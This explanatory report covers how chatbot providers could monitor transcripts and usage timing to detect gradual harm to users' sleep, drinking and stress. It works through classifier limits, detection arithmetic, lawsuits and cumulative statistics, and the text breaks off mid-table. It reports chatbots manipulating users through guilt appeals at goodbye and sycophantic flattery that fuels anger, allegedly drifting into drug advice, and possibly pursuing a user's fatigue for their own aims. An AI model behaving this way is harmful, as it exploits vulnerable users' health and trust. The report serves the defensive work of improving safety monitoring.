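# Detecting slow physiological influence on users through AI transcript and usage monitoring

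## What slow physiological influence is and what a provider can observe

Slow physiological influence is a gradual change in a user's sleep, substance use or stress, caused partly by a chatbot's replies over many sessions (continuous periods of use). Providers, the companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI, are best placed to notice such a change because they hold the transcripts and the records of when each person was active.

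"Slow physiological influence" is not a standard term. The closest concept in the research literature is the "longitudinal effect", which *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines as an impact that grows, or only appears, with longer use. Most of the paper's examples concern loneliness, dependence, lost skills and altered beliefs, and very few involve sleep or other bodily changes.

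### Three users

Three invented users show what the definition covers.

The late-night user is writing a novel with a chatbot's help. In January she stops at about eleven in the evening. By June she stops at half past one, though her alarm still rings at seven. A typical reply from the chatbot is "We're one scene from the end of the chapter. Shall we finish it tonight?" A good writing partner might say the same on a single evening, but when the chatbot does it every night, she loses an hour or two of sleep each time.

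The user who drinks likes to talk to the chatbot about his day when he gets home. The chatbot replies, "After a day like that, you've earned a glass of wine," and few people would object. Between spring and autumn he goes from one glass to most of a bottle, and the chatbot approves of each increase.

Suppose a stressed user tells a chatbot about her difficult manager, and it replies, "You have every right to be furious. What else has he done?" Saying this once is sympathetic, but if every conversation reopens the grievance and adds to it, she closes the app more wound up than when she opened it.

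The harm comes from repetition, so a reviewer who read any one of these replies would find nothing to object to. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who shows signs of mental distress ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens within one conversation, but the same ten signs spread over ten weekly sessions may point to something more dangerous.

Parts of all three stories appear in real use. One respondent to a survey in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reported spending "too much time at night talking to a character when I should be asleep". On substance use, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of 35,390 conversation excerpts that users of the companion app Replika had shared publicly, in which the harmful material included content about substance use or self-harm. Because users chose what to share, the excerpts cannot show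 how common the problem is. They also cannot show that the chatbot caused any later harm. (The section on message review covers the allegations in lawsuits over overdoses and suicides.) As for the stressed user, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found some in which Claude firmly judged people in the user's life, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic".

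### Where the influence could come from

The same pattern of replies can have three quite different origins, and the evidence for them is uneven.

A model might pursue the effect, keeping the novelist awake because a tired user served some aim of its own. There appears to be no confirmed public case of a deployed chatbot doing this. Mitchell and colleagues point out that private companies own most of the long-term conversation data. An outsider would therefore struggle to find a case if one existed, so the lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring.

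Some chatbot behaviour does look deliberate. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six apps that offer chatbots as friends, partners or wellness companions. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. The apps answered 37% of 1,200 farewells with a guilt appeal, a teaser or a similar tactic. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and curiosity and anger drove the effect more than enjoyment did. Anyone who gets such an answer after saying goodbye at midnight is in the same position as the late-night user. But the audit could not establish whether a company had asked for the tactic or training had produced it. Even a company that wants longer sessions has no obvious reason to want tired customers, so the lost sleep would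 still be a by-product of the design.

A model might also learn the habit because users rewarded it. One such case is well documented, though it involved no bodily measurement. Providers refine their models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, and it also ended up "fueling anger" and reinforcing negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited this tendency, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift.

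Offline tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it anyway. It began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after completing the release. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

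Other providers have reason to worry about the same thing. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The stressed user would very likely do the same, since agreement is pleasant at the time. The section on testing the model describes a controlled experiment on training with user feedback that explores this mechanism further.

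The last possibility is a side effect that nobody intended and ratings did not encourage. For example, a user may lose track of the evening because the chatbot is useful or the novel is absorbing. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts of mental harm that a support group had collected through an online form. Raters found loss of sleep in 15.7% of the accounts, compulsive use in 13.0% and intensive use in 22.7%. The median length of use was 12 months among the 64 reports that gave one. The form for relatives and friends had no question about sleep, so those who mentioned it did so unprompted. Because all the respondents had come forward to report harm and nobody verified their accounts, the paper makes no claim about prevalence or cause. The accounts also don't show whether the harm was an innocent side effect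 or came from a habit the model had learned.

Survey evidence covers a longer period but is less directly related to physiology. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained highly engaged socially with the chatbots tended to report lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. More than half the sample had dropped out by the follow-up, and well-being is at best an indirect indicator of sleep or stress hormone levels.

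There is strong evidence for how a learned habit arises, but it doesn't cover effects on the body. The evidence for a side effect includes lost sleep but cannot establish what caused it. Deliberate influence is possible, but there is no evidence of it. A provider needs to distinguish the three because their remedies differ. Changing the reward signals could remove a learned habit, but would do little about a side effect that arises because a novelist enjoys her work.

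### What the provider can see

OpenAI is a convenient example because it publishes a good deal about its data. The following table draws mainly on the May 18 version of its *US privacy policy* (2026).

| Data | What the provider has | What it could indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Message text | Prompts, replies and uploaded files | Remarks about tiredness, drinking or anger |
| Timestamps | Date and time of access, with time zone | Use that moves later into the night |
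| Session length | A simple calculation from the timestamps | Longer evenings |
| Stored memories | Details from earlier chats, if the user allows it | A drink after work as a settled routine |
| Ratings | Feedback on individual replies | Which replies the user welcomed |
| Flags | Marks from the provider's own safety checks | Only what those checks look for |
| Sleep, heart rate, blood tests | Nothing, unless the user connects health data | Change in the body itself |
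| Use of other services | Very little | Whether the user was awake elsewhere |

Providers already use some of this information. ChatGPT uses a model to guess whether an account belongs to someone under 18, and the model's inputs include the "typical times of day when someone is active" and patterns of use over time, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). A provider is therefore technically able to notice that a person's sessions have moved from eleven o'clock to half past one.

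The records are incomplete, however. When a user deletes a conversation, OpenAI removes it within 30 days unless it has a legal, safety or similar reason to keep it, and it deletes "temporary" chats on the same schedule. A change that develops over six months is hard to detect when large parts of the history are missing. Inactivity is also ambiguous, since a user who logs off at midnight may be asleep or using another chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues add that a person who never mentions a symptom may still have it.

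A chatbot provider can now receive data about its users' bodies. In 2026, OpenAI gave a limited group of ChatGPT users a health feature that could connect to Apple Health and medical records, and on July 23 it began a wider release to adults in the United States. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) lists sleep, activity, medications and lab results among the data. Apple Health data may also include heart rate, according to OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026). ChatGPT can also send an unprompted update when it detects a new trend in a person's Apple Health data, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

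If a user connects a sleep tracker, OpenAI could in principle compare the hours they sleep with the hours they spend chatting. The privacy notice doesn't list checking whether the chatbot is affecting the user's health as a use of the data, although a general clause about protecting users' safety might be broad enough to allow it. Connecting a tracker is also voluntary, and the people who do it are probably more attentive to their health than most and may not include the drinking user. For everyone else, the provider has to infer physical state from the text and timing of their chats.

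### What a monitor has to decide

Given these records, a monitor has three questions to answer:

1. Is the user's state changing?
2. Is the AI contributing to the change?
3. Is the change serious enough to act on?

A provider has to measure change against the user's own earlier pattern. Someone who has always worked nights and chats at three in the morning has not changed. The late-night user's timestamps do show a change in when she uses the chatbot, but the provider can only guess from them how she sleeps.

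Contribution is much harder to establish. The novelist may have a new baby or a deadline, and the chatbot may only be keeping her company. Influence can also run in both directions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) modelled conversations in which a user and a chatbot strengthened each other's false beliefs. It concluded that harm often comes from sustained reinforcement, and that a chatbot's own earlier messages strongly influence what it writes next. The paper is about belief, but the same loop could plausibly occur with the stressed user, whose anger draws a sympathetic reply that feeds the next complaint. A provider can document such a loop from logs of ordinary use, but can't prove from them that the user would have been calmer without it, because nobody randomly assigned her to one chatbot or another.

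Seriousness is partly a matter of judgment. Losing an hour of sleep is more serious for a lorry driver than for a student on holiday. The provider also needs far more certainty to lock an account or message a relative than to suggest that the user stop for the night.

### The arithmetic of detection

Most monitoring begins with a classifier, a model that scores text for a category such as self-harm. The provider chooses a threshold and flags any text that scores above it. A monitor for slow influence could score a user's whole history in the same way.

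Take 1,000 users, of whom 20 are affected. (The numbers are invented.) The base rate, the share of all users who are affected, is 2%. Suppose the monitor flags 16 of the 20, so that its detection rate is 80%. Suppose it also flags 49 of the 980 unaffected users, a false alarm rate of 5%. The provider now has 65 flagged users, and only 16 of them have the problem. This share, about 25%, is the precision. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the general rule is:

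precision = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more affected users. If it cut the false alarm rate to 1% and the detection rate to 50%, the monitor would flag about 20 people, half of them correctly, and would miss ten affected users instead of four.

The base rate matters even more. With 3 affected users in the thousand and the original settings, the monitor would flag two or three of them and about 50 unaffected users, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct.

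There seems to be no published base rate for slow physiological influence. The closest figures suggest it could be low. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's grasp of reality in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300. But these are rates per conversation, and privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts. The drinking user might have two hundred conversations in a year, none of which would count as severe.

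Morrin and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at 900 million people a week. A false alarm rate of just 0.1% would flag close to 900,000 people who have nothing wrong with them. How many such errors a provider can tolerate depends on what a flag does. OpenAI's age prediction applies the under-18 protections whenever a user's age is uncertain, and an adult misclassified as a minor can correct the mistake with a selfie. The novelist has no equally quick way to prove that she is sleeping well.

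## Message-by-message review and what its flags trigger

Message review runs a classifier on one message at a time, usually for several categories. When a score triggers a flag, the provider can change the chatbot's reply, show a helpline, send the conversation to a human reviewer, notify someone the user has named, or do nothing. This process works much better for a message about suicide than for one in which a novelist agrees to write one more scene.

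### How a message gets its score

OpenAI gives outside developers a free moderation model, and its documentation details the first step of this process, the review of each message. ChatGPT's own monitoring may work differently. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) mentions classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools, but doesn't explain how the company combines them.

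According to OpenAI's developer guide, the moderation model scores each text from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories and gives an overall verdict on whether the text is potentially harmful. Developers can act on that verdict or set a threshold for each category. OpenAI advises them to treat the scores as signals and not to block text automatically because of them.

A score represents the classifier's confidence that a text belongs in a category, not how serious the text is. In a hypothetical example, a line in a play where a character threatens suicide scores 0.95, while a vague remark from someone in real danger scores 0.4. Rising scores may therefore mean that a user is getting worse, or only that the user has become more explicit.

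The guide also warns that OpenAI will keep upgrading the model behind the scores, so developers may need to recalibrate their thresholds. This is a minor chore for a simple filter, but it matters more to anyone tracking a user over a year, because a jump in scores may come from a new version of the classifier rather than a change in the user.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the accuracy of the scores in each category as the area under the precision-recall curve. To calculate it, a tester gradually lowers the threshold, so that the classifier catches more of the harmful texts, and averages the precision along the way. A perfect classifier gets 1, and one that guesses at random gets roughly the base rate. OpenAI's model got 0.841 for self-harm in general, 0.826 for statements of intent and 0.673 for instructions. These results are respectable,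 but the tests date from September 2024 and used public data, which probably looks little like months of private conversation with a chatbot.

Message-by-message review also scores the chatbot's replies, and it can flag good ones. OpenAI notes that a refusal may count as harmful content if it discusses the harmful subject. A rise in flagged replies could therefore mean that the chatbot is giving worse advice or that it keeps recommending a helpline.

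### No category for sleep, drink or stress

OpenAI's 13 moderation categories cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Three of them cover self-harm: content that promotes or depicts it, statements of intent, and instructions. OpenAI gives suicide, cutting and eating disorders as examples of self-harm. No category mentions sleep loss, growing substance use or stress.

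In the three invented users' conversations, "Shall we finish it tonight?" fits no category. Neither does "You've earned a glass of wine", because adults may legally drink and the self-harm definitions don't mention alcohol. The stressed user might set off a harassment flag if she abuses her manager in strong enough terms. The reviewer would then be checking whether she was a danger to him, although she was the one coming to harm.

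Claude's published system is narrower. Anthropic runs a suicide and self-harm classifier on conversations in its Claude.ai app. Anthropic's protocol also covers users who want advice on helping someone else in distress, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. It does not cover a user who sleeps five hours a night and never mentions self-harm.

Some users say outright that they aren't sleeping. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a person who has been awake for two nights, feels invincible and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they can drive around the clock. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might miss the danger or take the claim as play, and that exploring the idea with curiosity "could subtly reinforce it". It said it was working on an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, that would explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend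 rest before any action.

This is the clearest public example of a provider treating lost sleep as a safety problem. The provider planned to remedy it with a better reply, which depends on the user mentioning the problem. Two nights without sleep add up to about 16 hours of lost sleep. The novelist, who loses an hour and a half each night, loses as much in 11 nights without telling the chatbot she is tired.

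### What a flag leads to

The table lists the main responses that OpenAI and Anthropic have described.

| Response | What prompts it | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| Changed reply | A ChatGPT reply that goes against the model's safety training | Blocks the reply automatically |
| Crisis resource | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm on Claude.ai | Shows a banner with sources of help |
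| Human review | A flagged ChatGPT account or conversation | Has trained staff assess it in context, who may dismiss it, escalate it or ban the user |
| Notice to a parent | Possible acute distress on a linked teenager's ChatGPT account | Alerts the parent without opening the chats |
| Notice to a trusted contact | Serious concern about self-harm in an adult who has opted in | Sends a short message after human review |
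| Police referral | An imminent and credible risk to other people | Contacts law enforcement |

The automatic block depends on a classifier, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some replies got through because the classifier underestimated how severe they were. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds. This helps catch replies that score just below the threshold, but not those that fit none of the classifier's categories.

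Showing a crisis banner takes few resources, and showing one by mistake does little harm. Anthropic's help page describes two forms of support: a list of helplines and a short digital safety plan that the user fills in.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out a more careful procedure for contacting another person:

1. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept.
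2. If the automated monitoring later detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and suggests how the user could start the conversation.
3. A small team of trained staff reviews the situation, with a target of under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief notice that self-harm came up. It contains no transcript.

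All this makes sense for a rare emergency but would be difficult to adapt for the user who drinks. He might reasonably object if ChatGPT messaged his brother about his drinking, and a small team couldn't review every case of someone opening a second bottle of wine.

Human review is the stage that can take a user's history into account. OpenAI says that its reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and "any relevant patterns of behavior over time". A reviewer who saw six months of the drinking user's chats would probably spot the trend. But his chats reach a reviewer only if something flags him, and none of his messages does. OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that some risks only become clear across a long conversation or several conversations. The section on linked conversations covers the safety summary, OpenAI's attempt to deal with these risks.

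ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. This could reach the late-night user because it depends on how long she has been chatting rather than on what she writes. But a session from 11:30 p.m. to 1:30 a.m. may not count as very long, even though it makes her lose sleep.

OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." For example, ChatGPT might recommend a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but much later give an answer that breaks its own rules.

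Tests from late 2025, on Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced, support the same conclusion. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of scenarios with several exchanges. For the older Opus 4.1, the figures were 97.2% and 56%. The two tests used different scenarios and criteria, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. Even so, testing only single messages would have made the two models look almost equally safe.

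### Raine v. OpenAI as a record of flags

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* gives an unusually detailed account of one user's flags over time. The account below is their allegation, and OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death.

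The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence, including 23 with more than 90%. More than half of the flags were therefore low-confidence. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

His use of ChatGPT changed over the same period. The Raines say he averaged 3.7 hours a day by March 2025, in sessions that often ran past two in the morning. They say two-thirds of his conversations included mental health themes, and that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline".

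If the figures are right and OpenAI's systems set the flags at the time, a weekly count would have shown the trend without a better classifier. If a user's flags arrived at random at a steady rate of 2.5 a week, a week with eight or more would occur about once in four and a half years. Real flags tend to cluster, because one bad evening can produce several, so a sensible provider would set the alert threshold higher than eight, but a sustained rate of 20 a week would exceed almost any threshold.

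The Raines also allege that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, so his use rose roughly tenfold while his flags rose seven to ten times. A monitor would therefore have shown a steep climb in the number of flagged messages, but might have shown almost no change in their share of all his messages. The number seems the better guide for a person at risk, since a tenfold increase in distressed messages is alarming however many harmless ones surround them.

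Reviewing each message alone can also miss a risk that earlier messages make clear. According to the Raines, OpenAI's moderation tool scored the last image their son uploaded, hours before his death, at 0% for self-harm risk, although dozens of earlier conversations made its meaning plain.

While the Raines' son was using ChatGPT, OpenAI's main published responses to self-harm were a supportive reply and a referral to a helpline. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of his conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI described a human review process for users who planned to harm others, and said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. It did not introduce parental controls until that autumn, or Trusted Contact until May 2026.

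In its answer to the suit, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company denies that ChatGPT caused his death and attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product, as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. It argues that the complaint quotes selectively from his chats. It says that he told ChatGPT he had first had suicidal thoughts at 11, years before he used it, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. The full logs are under seal, so outsiders cannot check either account. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing".

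If ChatGPT did refer one teenager to help more than 100 times, the hundredth referral was strong evidence that referrals weren't enough. A monitor can use that evidence without settling who is right about the cause. But message review treats each referral as a new event, so it can't detect that the previous 99 hadn't been enough.

The case is much less informative about false alarms. The Raines' lawyers examined his record because he had died. Nobody has published how many other users went from two flags a week to 20 and came to no harm, or were researching an essay or writing a play. Without that figure, no one can say how precise a weekly count would be.

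The newer responses also have gaps. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) covers a suit over a death in April 2026, when parental alerts already existed. His parents allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life at about 2:10 one morning, and that OpenAI did not notify them in the 23 days before he died. They also describe his use over nearly three years as occasional and not excessive. The alerts reach only parents who have linked their account to their child's.

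Raine is close to a best case for detecting slow physiological influence, because self-harm has its own flag categories, he discussed it openly, and the flags accumulated. The drinking user would generate no flags to count.

### The Nelson overdose suit

The suit over Samuel Nelson's fatal overdose is closer to the case of the drinking user. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drugs but over months began giving him tailored advice, and that its memory feature had stored details of his drug use. Even if the replies changed as alleged, that alone would not prove they caused his death.

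If the account is accurate, the chatbot's behaviour drifted as well as the user's. A provider could measure the chatbot's drift fairly easily by picking out a user's questions about drugs, marking each reply as a refusal or an answer, and checking whether the share of refusals fell from month to month. Message review would miss the fall because it checks only whether the current reply is acceptable, and each answer might go just slightly further than the one before.

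OpenAI's published categories cover part of this. The "illicit" category includes advice on committing illicit acts, so it might catch a reply about an illegal drug, but it fits poorly when the drug is legal or the user has a prescription. The self-harm intent category would probably miss these users too, since people who take drugs for pleasure or to relax don't mean to hurt themselves.

The stored memories are the harder part of the allegation for a provider to answer. A memory feature has already summarised the user's old messages, which weakens any argument that the provider cannot reasonably search through thousands of them. If the system uses a note that someone regularly takes a drug to personalise its advice, a safety check could use that note too.

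### Classifiers that score whole conversations

One obvious improvement is to give the classifier more of the conversation. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested a monitor called ASTRA that scores a complete conversation at once. ASTRA uses a language model, GPT-5, with a prompt written by clinicians that defines eight kinds of risky behaviour. The model marks each as present or absent.

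Four of the eight concern the user: thoughts of self-harm, thoughts of harming others, flirting, and using the tool for something other than therapy. The other four concern the AI therapist: responding badly to thoughts of self-harm, responding badly to thoughts of harming others, flirting, and making rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate remarks.

Three licensed clinicians wrote 100 imaginary therapy conversations for the test. About half were to have 15 to 30 turns and the rest 31 to 60. The clinicians aimed to make half of the risky behaviours subtle, such as a user thinking about not waking up. Two people then labelled each conversation, and a third settled disagreements. After the first 50, the team added possible harm to minors to the prompt and tested the revised prompt on the other 50.

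ASTRA's detection rate (sensitivity) ranged from 0.55 to 1.00 across the categories. It did best on users' thoughts of self-harm, where it found every case and raised no false alarms. The lowest rate, 0.55, was for rude or inappropriate remarks by the AI therapist in the second batch. With both batches combined, the rate was 0.68 for those remarks and 0.74 for bad responses to self-harm.

ASTRA was therefore better at detecting what users disclosed than what the AI did wrong. Monitoring for slow physiological influence depends more on the latter, because the question is whether the chatbot's replies are contributing. However, the second batch contained so few rude remarks that the true detection rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%.

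The perfect score on self-harm also calls for caution. The test included so few conversations that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5%, even though no false alarms occurred. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, a 5% rate gave a precision of 25%. The human raters also worked from the same prompt as ASTRA, so their agreement shows that the model can apply the clinicians' definitions, but not that those definitions identify the people who come to harm. Szoke and colleagues say the results don't show that ASTRA is ready for real use.

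A different approach is to monitor the chatbot's internal computation while it writes. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh et al., 2025) introduces GAUGE, a monitor built to detect replies that push a conversation in a harmful emotional direction without openly harmful language.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and choosing among them. GAUGE uses those probabilities, including the ones for words that the model never writes. It works as follows:

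1. At each step *k* of a reply, GAUGE records how probable the model considers each word in a fixed list of emotional words. This gives a list of numbers, *r*ₖ.
2. It averages these lists over the whole reply to get a profile, *z*.
3. Beforehand, the researchers ran the same procedure on dialogues that people had labelled safe or harmful. Each harmful dialogue pulled a reference profile, *λ*, towards its own profile, and each safe one pushed *λ* away.
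4. The main score is the cosine of the angle between the two profiles:

score = cos(*λ*, *z*) = (*λ* · *z*) / (|*λ*| × |*z*|)

A score near 1 means the reply leans in the same emotional direction as the harmful examples, and a score near −1 means it leans the opposite way. A second score measures how strongly the emotional words feature in the reply, to catch conversations that stay dark without getting darker. GAUGE needs no additional model and slowed the chatbot by only 2–3% in the researchers' measurements. But it needs the model's internal probabilities, so the provider would usually have to run it.

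The gain in accuracy was modest. Given one harmful and one safe dialogue picked at random, GAUGE's best version scores the harmful one higher 67% of the time, compared with 59% for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and 50% for chance.

In a second test, GAUGE missed 18 of 299 prompts that were inappropriate for children, while Llama Guard missed 291. Park and colleagues don't report how many harmless prompts GAUGE blocked. A monitor that blocked nearly everything would also do well on this test, so we can infer little from it about how many ordinary conversations GAUGE would interrupt.

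Sympathy is especially hard for GAUGE to score correctly. Park and colleagues point out that "I understand why you feel hopeless" may receive a high risk score even when a good therapist would say the same thing. The stressed user's chatbot presents the same difficulty, because "You have every right to be furious" contains an angry word whether it calms her down or winds her up, and GAUGE doesn't measure how she felt afterwards. GAUGE would probably miss the chatbot's replies to the drinking user altogether, because a chatbot that recommends a glass of wine tends to sound cheerful.

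Neither study measured sleep, substance use or stress, or followed a person across conversations. Szoke and colleagues used imaginary patients who each appeared once, and Park and colleagues used separate dialogues from existing collections. A provider that ran either monitor on all two hundred of the drinking user's conversations in a year would get two hundred separate results and have no tested method for combining them.

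## Why harm spread over many sessions escapes message review

Message review misses slow influence for two reasons. First, the harm may lie in the sequence of replies, so each reply complies with the provider's policy and even a perfect classifier would pass it. Second, any trace of the influence in a single session can be much smaller than the ordinary variation between sessions.

Collecting more sessions can help with the statistical problem, but it does little to settle what the monitor should look for, which someone has to decide first.

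### Harm that lies in the sequence

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. But over many sessions the chatbot keeps confirming the same interpretation, and the person may find it harder to consider any other. The stressed user is in much the same position. The paper offers the scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens often.

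They also argue that accumulation is more than a count of small failures. Repeating a claim can make it seem more credible, and a later reply can correct an earlier mistake. Order and timing matter too. Ten invitations to write one more scene are harmless on ten free Saturdays, but not on ten consecutive work nights. A monitor that only counted the invitations would treat both cases the same.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give this kind of harm a formal definition, which they call conversational risk accumulation. A turn is one user message and the reply to it. A session shows accumulated risk if it meets three conditions:

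1. The session as a whole breaks a policy.
2. Every turn, scored alone, falls below the threshold for a flag.
3. A scoring rule that also takes account of the earlier turns does reach its own threshold.

The last condition limits the definition to harm that the history reveals. If the user who drinks never mentions how much he drinks, his sessions don't meet this condition, no matter how much he is harmed.

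The novelist's sessions don't meet the first condition, because no published policy appears to forbid helping someone with a novel until half past one. Mishra and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who try to extract forbidden material, for example by splitting a dangerous request into innocent-looking questions. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with a monitor that looks for the earliest reply that would complete a harmful set of answers. In both cases the parts add up to something a policy already forbids. In the novelist's case, a monitor has no violation to find until a provider writes a rule about cumulative loss of sleep.

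Where a rule does exist, reading the whole conversation can work well. Mishra and colleagues trained a monitor on artificial dialogues and tested it on 750 human-written attacks and 222 harmless conversations. When comparing an attack with a harmless conversation, the monitor scored the attack higher about 92% of the time. The rate was over 99% for Qwen3Guard, an existing safety classifier, and about 70% for a small version of Llama Guard 3. But each test conversation contained only three user messages, far fewer than a user would send over six months of evening sessions.

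*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examined messages between players on the games platform and concluded that message-level moderation misses harm that depends on the conversation. Some players deliberately split harmful content across several messages. The three invented users have no such intention, but a filter that checks one message at a time would also miss harm that builds up across their messages.

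Some evidence supports scoring conversations in small pieces. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scored mental health conversations both as a whole and one exchange at a time, and the average of the separate scores closely tracked the overall score, as one would expect if bad conversations consist mostly of bad replies. However, scoring each exchange separately can't measure how earlier context changes the meaning of a later exchange, which slow influence depends on.

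OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to use earlier context, but only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others, not for sleep, drinking or stress.

Li and colleagues warn against concluding that a chatbot is safe for sustained use just because a sample of its replies contained nothing unacceptable.

### A signal smaller than ordinary variation

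Suppose a provider builds a classifier that scores each session for a risk, such as encouragement to drink. The scores will vary for many harmless reasons, including the topic, the user's mood and the length of the session.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Each user's session scores follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An unaffected user's scores average 0, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. An affected user's scores average 0.2. For now, each session is assumed to be independent of the others. The monitor flags any session that scores above 3.

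The monitor flags 0.135% of an unaffected user's sessions, or one in 740, and 0.26% of an affected user's, or one in 390. After 100 sessions, 23% of affected users have at least one flag, but so do 13% of unaffected users, so a flag is weak evidence that a user is affected. It is weaker still after 400 sessions, when the figures are 64% and 42%. Lowering the threshold to 2 doesn't help either, because the monitor would then flag 90% of unaffected users at least once in 100 sessions.

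The monitor can do much better if it keeps all the scores and tests each user's average. High and low scores partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the average shrinks to 1/√*n* after *n* sessions, while the shift stays at 0.2. Measured in standard deviations of the average, the signal is therefore:

signal = 0.2 × √*n*

The table shows the share of affected users whom this test detects if the provider sets the false alarm rate at 0.135%.

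| Sessions | Signal | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.26% |
| 25 | 1 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 2 | 16% |
| 225 | 3 | 50% |
| 400 | 4 | 84% |

After 100 sessions, the test detects fewer affected users than the single-session flags did (16% versus 23%), but its false alarm rate is almost a hundred times lower. After 400 sessions, it detects most affected users.

Detection is slow because it improves only with the square root of the number of sessions. At 200 sessions a year, 400 sessions take two years. If the shift were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the same detection rate would take 1,600 sessions, or eight years. Larger changes, such as the rise in weekly flags alleged in the Raine case, are much easier to detect.

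### Adding up the evidence as it arrives

When a test averages a user's whole history, ordinary sessions from before the influence began dilute the later ones. If 100 affected sessions followed 300 ordinary ones, they would raise the overall average by only 0.05, and the test would detect 2.3% of affected users instead of 16%.

A cumulative monitor avoids this by keeping a running total that can start again. The standard version is the CUSUM rule (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page published in 1954. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) introduce it with a shift of the same size as in this illustration, 0.2 standard deviations, which an ordinary control chart misses. The rule is:

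*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

- *x*ₜ is the risk score of session *t*.
- *S*ₜ₋₁ is the running total after the previous session. It starts at 0.
- *k* is an allowance that the monitor subtracts every time. It is usually half the shift that the monitor is meant to detect, so here it is 0.1.
- max(0, …) resets the total to 0 whenever it would become negative, so that a long quiet period can't offset a later rise.
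- *S*ₜ is the new total. The monitor flags the user when it reaches a chosen threshold, *h*.

For an unaffected user, each session lowers the total by 0.1 on average, and the total keeps returning to 0. For an affected user, each session raises it by 0.1 on average. Here is the rule at work on seven invented scores:

| Session | Score | Calculation | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 + 0.4 − 0.1 | 0.3 |
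| 2 | −0.9 | 0.3 − 0.9 − 0.1 = −0.7 | 0 |
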